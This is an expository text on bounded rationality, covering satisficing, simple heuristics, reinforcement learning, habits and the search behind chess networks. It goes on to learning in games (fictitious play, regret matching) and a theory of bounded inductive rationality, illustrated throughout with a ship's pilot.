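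### Satisficing and simple rules

In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A ship's pilot who picks the right channel by tossing a coin is rational only in the substantive sense. Simon thought economists had studied substantive rationality and neglected the procedures that people with limited time and memory can use.

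The best known of these procedures is satisficing, which means taking the first option you find that is good enough. An agent can tell whether an option is good enough without looking at any of the others. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options, of which a few were very good and most were mediocre. About a tenth had a utility above 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that looks at options in random order and takes the first one above 0.81 will look at about ten on average. It would still look at about ten if there were a billion options, provided the same share were good enough.

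The agent also needs to know what counts as good enough. Simon suggested that people raise their aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't, so they learn the level from experience. Russell and Subramanian reply that this describes many real decision-makers but isn't a general theory of how a limited agent ought to choose.

Satisficing saves effort by accepting a slightly worse result, but Gigerenzer claims that a simple rule can give better results than a fuller calculation. He follows Simon in comparing rationality to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other. On this view, which he calls ecological rationality, a rule is rational if it works in the environment where people use it.

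In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best on twenty sets of real data, such as the populations of German cities and the salaries of professors. The task was to say which of two items scored higher. Take-the-best checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. It chooses between the two items using the first clue that favours one of them, and ignores the rest. The researchers compared this with multiple regression, which weights and adds up all the clues. Each method learned from half of the items in a data set and then made predictions about the other half.

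| | Clues used, on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the old data and worse on the new because some of the patterns it fitted were coincidences. A pilot who fits a complicated formula to twenty passages could make the same mistake.

The difference of three percentage points is small, and other calculations can do better than ordinary regression. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best is equivalent to a Bayesian calculation with an infinitely strong prior assumption about how much the clues matter. Ordinary regression is the same calculation with no such assumption. In their simulations, versions with a prior of intermediate strength beat both. So giving the weaker clues less weight worked better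 than ignoring them, at least when the extra time and effort didn't matter.

### Are the simple rules optimal?

For most people choosing between two channels, the extra work takes time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that we understand human thinking as the optimal use of limited computing resources. They score each procedure a brain could carry out by the expected utility of its results, minus the utility it is expected to lose by running the procedure. Suppose a quick look at the swell leads to the right channel 90% of the time and a full calculation does so 96% of the time. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, and the delay from calculating subtracts 0.1, the quick look scores 0.90 and the calculation 0.86. So a rule that ignores information can be optimal even when a calculation that used it would be more accurate.

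Gigerenzer thinks economists missed the point of Simon's bounded rationality when they turned it into optimisation under constraints. To work out which rule is optimal, we need a list of what might happen. In a large world nobody has that list, so there may be no optimum for the rule to match. He also doubts that the consistency required by expected utility theory matters much in practice. He and two colleagues found over 100 studies in which people had cyclic preferences, but no evidence that anyone had become a money pump. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a study that only records preferences gives nobody the chance to lose money.

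Another worry is that almost any habit looks optimal if we are free to assume that the alternatives were costly enough. We can avoid this by fixing the costs before looking at what people do. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice*, used machine learning to find the best procedures for choosing between gambles when gathering information has a price, then compared them with people's choices in a large experiment. The method found several known rules of thumb as well as new ones. People mostly adapted their strategies to the kind of gamble, but did not take full advantage of its structure. People's choices can therefore fall short of the theory's standard, which counts in the theory's favour. Even so, Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, distinguishes using the theory to study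 the mind from using it as a standard for how people ought to think, and questions the second use.

Neither side wants the veteran pilot to work out expected utilities as the ship approaches the bar, but they disagree about what would show that her habit is a good one. If the port has records of thousands of passages, someone ashore can calculate whether any other rule a pilot could apply in time would have done better. But if the bar starts to shift in ways nobody has recorded, that calculation will be out of date too, and the port will have to judge her by how her next passages go.

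## Learning from reward, and how it combines with planning

The veteran pilot probably learned her trade from how her passages went, which is much the same way the port would judge her. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and put food outside. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it worked the loop or lever by accident. Its escape times fell only gradually over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that the cat had not understood the mechanism, since a cat that did would have escaped quickly on every trial after its first success.

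In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike turned this into the law of effect. Satisfaction that closely follows a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, so the animal is more likely to repeat the response in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection. An animal that learns this way doesn't need to expect the food or know why the door opens.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning what to do from the rewards that past actions brought, makes the law precise enough to run on a computer. Suppose an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward an action brings. Each time it tries the action, it changes the estimate:

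Q_new = Q_old + α × (reward − Q_old)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects. Suppose a pilot starts with an estimate of 0.5 for an anchorage, her learning rate is 0.2, and her next three visits bring rewards of 1, 1 and 0:

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68

0.68 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.68) = 0.544

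The three rewards average two thirds, but the estimate is lower because the starting guess still carries about half the weight and the latest visit counts for more than the earlier ones. Favouring recent visits helps if the seabed is shifting. If the odds never change, it keeps the estimate fluctuating forever, and the pilot would do better to use a learning rate of 1/n on her nth visit, which makes Q the plain average of every reward so far. Reward is a number the agent receives, and the pilot can't learn from the update whether the reward is worth having.

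### Learning from delayed rewards

Turning into the deep channel earns a pilot nothing in itself. It is worth doing because of where it leads. Christopher Watkins found a way to learn the value of such actions in 1989 and called it Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each action a in each state s. After acting, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new state s′, and makes this change:

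Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q_old(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, b) is the agent's highest current estimate for any action b in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose a pilot starts with every estimate at 0 and repeats one passage. She turns into the channel at the harbour mouth, which earns 0, and then follows it to the berth, which earns 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The first passage raises her estimate for following the channel to 0.5 but leaves turning into it at 0. On the second passage, turning takes her to a state she now values at 0.5, so her estimate for turning rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. On the third it reaches 0.45. If she continues, her estimates approach 1 for following the channel and 0.9 for turning into it, even though she never draws a map.

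Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 on the true values under the best policy, provided that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair;
- the average reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action;
- rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1;
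- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the last condition. A constant rate of 0.2 fails it because the corrections never become small enough for the estimate to settle. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly, so the estimate may stop moving before it reaches the true value.

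The agent can act at random throughout and still learn what the best policy is. By the theorem, then, the learner eventually reaches the same result that the calculator gets from a correct model, without needing to know any of the probabilities.

### Where learning stops short

Trying every option infinitely often is a demanding requirement, and a sensible-looking learner may not meet it. In the earlier case, early arrival is worth 1, late arrival 0.8 and grounding 0, and the short channel is the better choice because the risk of grounding is only 5%. Suppose a pilot knows the value of the long channel, learns about the short one with a learning rate of 0.2, and always takes the channel with the higher estimate. He starts with an estimate of 0.9 for the short channel. However many good passages he has, the estimate stays below 1, so a single grounding cuts it by a fifth, to below 0.8. He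 then switches to the long channel, which is always worth what he expects, so he never goes back. He is bound to end up with the worse channel, because he will eventually run aground if he keeps taking the short one.

Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. The remedy is exploration, or sometimes choosing what looks worse to learn more. But exploration can be harmful. An agent that learns only from reward has to hit a rock to find out that it will sink the ship, whereas one that calculates can learn this from a chart. The theorem doesn't account for ships lost during exploration.

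The other conditions also often fail. A real harbour has too many states for a pilot to visit each one even once, so she has to generalise from similar ones. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly unless the agent stores its estimates in a table. If two states look alike to the pilot but differ in ways she can't see, she will average over them. If other pilots are learning at the same time, the rewards change as they learn.

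### Matching and melioration

In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported an experiment in which pigeons could peck at two keys for food. Food came due on each key at irregular intervals and then waited until the bird pecked. When one key paid every 2.25 minutes on average and the other every 4.5 minutes, the first provided two thirds of the food and got about two thirds of the pecks. Across several such pairs of schedules, the pigeons came close to this rule, now known as the matching law:

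pecks on A / all pecks = food from A / all food

A bird in this experiment had good reason to divide its pecks between the keys, because food might be waiting on the poorer one. In 1979, Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested whether pigeons match because it gets them the most food. They changed one key so that it gave food after an irregular number of pecks. Only pecking brought food closer on that key, whereas food on the timed key could become available while the bird was elsewhere. To get the most food, the bird should therefore have spent nearly all its time on the key that counted pecks and visited the other briefly. The pigeons still roughly matched, and got less food than they could have.

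Herrnstein and William Vaughan explained matching by a process they called melioration. The animal shifts towards whichever option is currently paying more for the time spent on it, and stops shifting when the two pay equally. This sounds like a reasonable way to look for the best policy, but it can lead to the worst one. Let x be the share of recent rounds in which an agent chose A, and suppose the payoffs are:

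A pays 5 − 4x

B pays 4 − 4x

When an agent chooses A in a share x of rounds and B in the rest, A gives a reward of 5 − 4x and B gives 4 − 4x. A always gives 1 more than B, so the agent keeps shifting towards A. At a share of 50%, A gives 3 and B gives 2, and at 90%, A gives 1.4 and B gives 0.4. But each shift towards A lowers the agent's average reward, which is x(5 − 4x) + (1 − x)(4 − 4x) = 4 − 3x. An agent who always chooses B gets 4 a round, and one who always chooses A gets 1.

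Coffee may work this way for a tired pilot. Each cup makes him more alert than he would be without it, but the more he has drunk lately, the less alert he is, whether or not he has another. The meliorating agent judges the current rewards of A and B correctly but overlooks how its choices affect later rewards. If x covers the last ten rounds, choosing A once gains 1 immediately but reduces the reward in each of the next ten rounds by 0.4, for a net loss of 3. An agent who always chooses A also obeys the matching law perfectly, since A accounts for all its choices and all its rewards.

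Vaughan tested pigeons in 1981 on schedules whose payoffs depended on how the bird had recently divided its time. The birds drifted into a division that earned them less food. A Q-learning agent could avoid this if its state included its last ten choices, because its updates could then link later losses to the choice that caused them. It would also have to give future rewards enough weight. If a reward in the next round is worth less than about 72% of the same reward now, the immediate gain from A outweighs the discounted losses, and choosing A is the best policy by the agent's own standard.

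### Cached values and forward planning

Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning the agent stores how good each action has turned out to be but not what the action leads to. These stored numbers are cached values, because they save the results of past experience for quick use. A *model-based* agent stores which actions lead to which outcomes and what each outcome is worth, and works out the value of each action when it has to choose.

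Suppose the pilot who has learned that turning into the channel is worth 0.9 hears on the radio that a strike has closed the berth. If she relied only on cached values, she would turn into the channel anyway. Her first wasted trip would lower only her estimate for following the channel. Her estimate for turning would still be 0.9, because she made that turn before she found the berth closed. A planner would set the value of the berth to 0 and recalculate before leaving the harbour mouth. Choosing from cached values takes little computation, but it makes changes of plan slow. Planning has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

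An agent can use both planning and caching. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain in a given case. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early in training. Caching should take over once experience is plentiful, especially where planning would take many steps and errors would accumulate.

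Watkins and Dayan point out that an agent who remembers its past episodes can apply the update to each one again. If it replays them endlessly, with suitable learning rates, it ends up with the same values as an agent who builds a model from those episodes and calculates the best policy for it. So an agent who replays its experience a moderate number of times is partway between learning and planning.

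### Rats and habits

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell whether an animal acts from a cached value. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they put the rats off one of the foods by following it with an injection that made them ill. They gave the rats the lever again but supplied no food. The rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free ones.

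Without the food, the rats had no chance to learn from a new, bad result of pressing, so a cached value for pressing would have stayed high. The rats must have combined the fact that the lever produced that pellet with the fact that the pellet was now bad, which the law of effect can't explain.

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Making the food repulsive reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The second group's pressing had become a habit in the strict sense, a response that doesn't depend on the current value of its outcome. Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal would predict this result. If the veteran's skill is a habit of this kind, her long practice carries the same risk.

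### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues designed a task in 2011 to measure caching and planning in people. A participant first chooses the left or the right symbol. The left symbol leads to screen L 70% of the time and to screen R 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more symbols, each of which pays money with a probability that changes slowly.

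The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant values everything at 0.5, chooses left, lands on screen R against the odds, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the simplest kind of caching raises left to 0.6, so the participant should choose left again. A planner credits the win to screen R, which rises to 0.6, and then calculates:

Left: (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

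Right: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

The planner should switch to the right symbol, which leads to screen R more often. The seventeen participants seemed to use both caching and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as caching predicts, but the effect was weaker after a rare transition, as planning predicts.

Later work has made both parts of this result less certain. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that a model-free learner can produce choices that look planned if it uses a richer description of its situation, such as which screen gave a reward last time. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that, conversely, people who only plan can appear to mix planning with caching if they misunderstand how the task works. They found signs of such misunderstandings in earlier data, and when they ran the task again with fuller instructions,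 participants behaved almost entirely like planners. Researchers can therefore use the task to rule out particular models of what someone is doing, but not to measure directly how much of a choice is habit.

Researchers have also found it hard to produce habits in people by training alone. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who practised for three days kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who practised for one day did not. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to create habits by overtraining, and in 2022, a preregistered study by Eva Pool and colleagues in four laboratories found no overall effect of the amount of training.

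This doesn't prove that people lack such habits. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with a pilot's thousands of passages. People may also have habits that they can override when they have a moment to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for this in 2019 by having people practise which key to press for each symbol and then changing some of the pairings. The old responses came back when participants had to answer within a fraction of a second, but not when they had more time. So a test that gives people time to reconsider may miss a habit that would appear in an emergency.

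### Chess with the planning switched off

We can remove the planning from a chess program and see how well it plays on learned values alone. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In normal play it searches ahead, using the policy network to pick out promising lines and the value network to evaluate the positions at the end of them.

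In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between chess programs with and without search. The entrants included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, and Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine.

| Elo rating in the tournament | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
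| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 (0.05 seconds for each possible move) | | | 2711 |

By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search should score about 94% against its value network alone and 98% against its policy network alone. Even playing with the value network alone involves looking one move ahead, because the program uses the network to rate the position after each legal move.

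Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, to evaluate moves without any search. It reached a playing rating of 2299, higher than either of AlphaZero's networks alone. But it learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which searched ahead to produce each one. Generating them all would have taken about 24 years without running computations in parallel. The network's success therefore doesn't show that judgement can replace calculation, because its judgement was distilled from calculation. Human expert intuition may have a different origin. The network didn't just memorise the evaluations, since almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Its rating remained well below Stockfish's 2711.

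AlphaZero's networks also learned from search, not only from wins and losses. During training, the policy network learned to predict the moves that the search selected, and the improved network then guided the next search, so calculation and learning improved each other in turn.

Accurate values for single moves don't guarantee that a series of moves will form a plan. When the transformer rated several moves as near-certain wins, it could start on one way of finishing the game and then switch to another, and it sometimes drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

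The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which the researchers called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence is too limited for that label, because nobody has tested these networks in slow games. This matters when comparing the network with calculation, because people have little time to calculate in fast games.

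These ratings date from 2024, and networks without search have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 2374 for a network that picks a move directly and 2466 when the same network rates the position after each legal move. Monroe and colleagues set the scale by giving the 2024 transformer its old rating of 2299. The higher figure is close to AlphaZero's 2470 with search, although the ratings come from different tournaments, so the comparison is rough. This network also learned from a program that searches, by training on games Leela had played against itself. When Monroe and colleagues built the network into Leela's search, it made Leela more than 100 points stronger than an older network did, so search was still useful with the better network.

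### Networks that learn to look ahead

"Without search" means only that no program outside the network is trying out moves, and the network may still do something similar inside. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network on puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve. They trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to find the move the player should make after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time.

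A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also blocked a single connection that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the traces were faint at that distance and depended heavily on the kind of position.

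A network that looks ahead doesn't always play the best move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network ranked the winning move first and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a newer Leela network gives a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivers checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

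A learned preference for safe moves seems to be overriding a correct calculation here, but the preference may still be useful over whole games. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone. It got better at finding winning combinations, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but, whatever the cause, its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

Since Leela's networks learned from a searching program, they might have picked up look-ahead by imitating it. Experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't always undo a push, show that an agent can learn to plan without such imitation. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by a model-free method. They found that it formed plans internally, that changing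 these plans changed what it did, and that it played better when it had extra time to compute before acting.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network's internal plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network often moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before making a push it couldn't undo. Training had encouraged this pacing. The network learned from reward when a delay was worthwhile, so it didn't have to calculate how long to compute.

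## Repeated choice as the standard of rationality

A pilot's expectations don't affect how a sandbar shifts. But suppose the smuggler's pilot also has to get past a customs cutter. Its captain can watch only one of the two channels, and she catches him if they choose the same one. Suppose too that both channels are deep enough today, and that each passage scores 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. This is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

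To calculate the expected utility of the short channel, the pilot needs the probability that the captain will be watching it. That probability depends on where the captain expects him to go, which in turn depends on what she thinks he expects her to do. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that maximising expected utility is undefined in such cases until we assume something about how the other people will behave.

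Game theorists commonly assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. In the customs game, the only equilibrium is for both to choose by tossing a coin, and each then averages 0. But if the captain tosses a coin, the pilot also averages 0 by always taking the short channel, so the calculation gives him no reason to toss one himself.

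### Reasoning to an equilibrium or adapting to one

Players can reach an equilibrium by reasoning their way to it, which Binmore called *eductive*, or by adapting over many plays, which he called *evolutive*. More computing power can't remove every obstacle to eductive reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes Binmore's case of two players who are Turing machines (idealised computers), each with a full description of the other. If each machine works out what the other will do before choosing its own move, both calculations go on forever and neither machine moves. So a machine can't predict its opponent perfectly and also take part in the game.

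Even when the reasoning ends, it may not pick out one result. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, so each hunter should do whatever the other does. Theorists have proposed many ways to narrow down the possibilities. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, said it was easy to name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which moves can convey information, and that one could make a serious case for each.

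Walliser (1998), in *A spectrum of equilibration processes in game theory*, ranked four routes to equilibrium by how much thinking they demand. Eductive players, who simulate each other perfectly and reach equilibrium at once, need the most, and evolution needs the least. In between are players who update their beliefs about what others will do, followed by players who only adjust to their own past payoffs.

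In the evolutionary version, nobody needs to learn anything, because successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. Binmore hoped to explain consistent preferences this way, since ideas that lead people into mistakes should spread less. Robert Sugden objected that people hold many ideas at once, so an idea may spread because it works well with most others, yet still work badly for someone who combines it with the wrong one. Selection among ideas therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who hold them are rational.

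### Fictitious play

In the late 1940s, George Brown proposed a simple rule, which he called fictitious play, for players who update their beliefs. Each player assumes that the other chooses at random, with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Brown meant it as a way for a computer to find the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

Suppose the captain and the pilot both begin with the short channel, and keep to their last choice if the past frequencies are tied. In round 2, the captain has seen only the short channel, so she stays. The pilot has also seen her only in the short channel, so he switches to the long one and gets through. In round 3, his record is one passage through each channel. That is a tie, so she stays, and he gets through again. By round 4, he has used the long channel twice and the short one once, so she moves to the long channel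 and catches him. Play continues like this:

| Rounds | Captain | Pilot | Winner of each round | Captain's average score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Short | Captain | 1 |
| 2–3 | Short | Long | Pilot | −0.33 |
| 4–7 | Long | Long | Captain | 0.43 |
| 8–13 | Long | Short | Pilot | −0.23 |
| 14–21 | Short | Short | Captain | 0.24 |
| 22–31 | Short | Long | Pilot | −0.16 |

From the third run on, each run is two rounds longer than the one before but makes up a smaller share of all the rounds so far. After 993 rounds, the captain's average is −0.03. Neither player tosses a coin, but their averages approach the 0 that coin-tossing would have given them.

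Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game. The players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the best average each can guarantee by randomising. Convergence may take a long time, as the number of rounds in Robinson's proof grows exponentially with the number of strategies, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error over t rounds always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in the customs game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refutes this for players who may break ties however they like.

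Robinson's result is about payoffs, and the frequencies with which the players choose each action need not settle. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives conditions under which these frequencies never settle in games where one player has a region of equilibrium strategies.

In other games, even the payoffs may differ from those in equilibrium. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a game in which two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first scores 1 if the numbers match. The second scores 1 if his number is one higher than hers, counting 1 as one higher than 3. Otherwise they score nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to choose all three numbers equally often. But if they both start with 1, he moves to 2, she follows him there, he moves to 3, and they keep cycling through the numbers.

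If these players also repeat their last choice when there is a tie, the runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds, and each later run is nearly half as long again as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up roughly a third of all play, and the frequencies never settle. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran the game for many rounds and found the same lengthening cycle. However, *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes a starting point from which the players do approach the equilibrium.

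The players whose choices cycle do better than they would in equilibrium. One of them scores in every round, so they earn 1 point a round between them, whereas in equilibrium they would earn two thirds of a point between them on average. Missing the equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that they are irrational.

A more serious problem is that a fictitious player can be easy to exploit. If the pilot knows that the captain always watches the channel he has used more often, he can take the other one and get through every time. He will use the two channels about equally often, so she would have caught him about half the time by always watching the same one.

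### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposed regret matching, a rule for players who adapt without working out a best reply. Suppose the captain has played ten rounds and watched the short channel in six of them, including the latest. In those six rounds, the pilot took the short channel twice and the long channel four times. The captain scored −2 in them and would have scored 2 by watching the long channel instead, a difference of 4, so her average regret over the ten rounds is 0.4.

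She divides this regret by a fixed number, say 4, to get the probability that she switches to the long channel, here 10%. Otherwise she stays where she is. If she had more options, she would do the same for each, and would never switch to one that would have done worse. The fixed number has to be large enough that she always has some chance of staying. Without that chance, two people who want to meet at one of two anchorages but start at different ones might swap places forever.

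Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows this rule, then with probability 1 the frequencies of their joint choices converge to the set of *correlated equilibria*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, suppose two ships approach a narrow channel from opposite ends, and a harbour light signals one of them, chosen at random, to go and the other to wait. Neither captain can gain by ignoring the light if the other obeys it. If the captains tossed separate coins instead, they would sometimes both go and sometimes both wait.

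In a correlated equilibrium, no player who is told to do one thing would do better on average by doing another. Regret applies the same comparison to past play. It measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one choice with another every time she made it. So the frequencies of the players' combined choices converge to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if everyone's regrets shrink to zero. The players need no outside signal, such as a harbour light, because they all see the same history, which can coordinate their choices. For the same reason, Hart and Mas-Colell did not expect regret matching always to lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently. Their theorem also does not imply that play settles on a single correlated equilibrium.

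The captain has to know what the other channel would have earned her to calculate her regret. Hart and Mas-Colell modified the rule in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for players who know only their own options and past payoffs, which is all a reward learner has. Young claims in *Learning by trial and error* that players who don't even know what game they are in can eventually reach Nash equilibrium behaviour by trial and error, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

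But regret assumes that everything else would have stayed the same if the agent had chosen differently. This is doubtful when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an example based on Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing when someone has predicted your choice. Let p be the probability that an agent takes option 1, and suppose the options pay:

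Option 1: 1/4 + p/2

Option 2: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

An agent who always takes option 1 gets a reward of 3/4, but regrets missing the reward of 1 that option 2 would have given. An agent who always takes option 2 has no regret, but gets only 1/4. Minimising regret therefore means choosing the lower reward. Some philosophers would still defend option 2 because it gives a higher reward for any fixed p, but it is odd to call a method of learning rational when it reliably leads to a lower reward.

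### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality using only the rewards an agent actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assign any reward to the options the agent turned down.

The definition has two conditions, and the first is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. After T rounds, its average overestimate is:

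(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward)

This average may stay above zero forever, as long as the excess shrinks towards zero. The condition is easy to meet, since a pilot can take the worst option every day and still satisfy it by expecting the worst result.

The second condition concerns *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. One hypothesis might recommend the short channel every round and promise 0.9. If the pilot estimates only 0.8 for a round, the hypothesis outpromises him, which in the theory means he rejects it.

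He may reject a hypothesis a finite number of times without giving a reason. To go on rejecting it forever, he has to test it. A *test set* is a set of rounds in which he took the recommended option, and the hypothesis's *record* is the sum over those rounds of:

reward − promise

The agent *covers* a hypothesis if he rejects it only finitely often, or if its record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which he rejects it. Suppose the short channel is safe 85% of the time, with early arrival still worth 1 and grounding 0. The hypothesis's record then falls by 0.05 per test on average. It is about −5 after 100 tests and keeps falling, so the pilot may reject the hypothesis as long as he tests it now and then. If the channel is safe 95% of the time, the record rises by 0.05 per test on average. To cover the hypothesis, he must then estimate at least 0.9 in all but finitely many rounds,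 and he can't do this without overestimating unless he also earns that much.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in a chosen set. The pilot who permanently gave up the short channel after an unlucky grounding doesn't qualify, because he no longer tested it and so the record stopped falling.

An agent that drops the promises and just follows whichever rule has brought the highest rewards, as in Thorndike's law of effect, can end up favoring a worse rule if it tests different rules on different problems. Suppose the options give rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One rule always picks the higher number. Another picks the lowest number above a half, if there is one, and otherwise the highest number. If the agent tests the first rule in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, the first earns 0.4 and the second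 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. With promises, the first rule can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. It always delivers exactly what it promises, so the agent has no reason to reject it.

Testing at random would also solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on having a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

### Running an auction among hypotheses

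Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to prove that such agents can exist. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money and has to bid less.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over all rounds, so even one that has lost everything eventually has enough for another test. But the average amount paid out per round shrinks to zero. Since the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, its average overestimate shrinks to zero or below.

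The agent must do slightly more computing than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, one of them could predict the agent's choice and always recommend a different option, with a promise of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis again and again without ever testing it.

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality requires the designer to find the best program in advance. The auction is a general method that doesn't require this search, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the limit.

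### Betting on digits of pi

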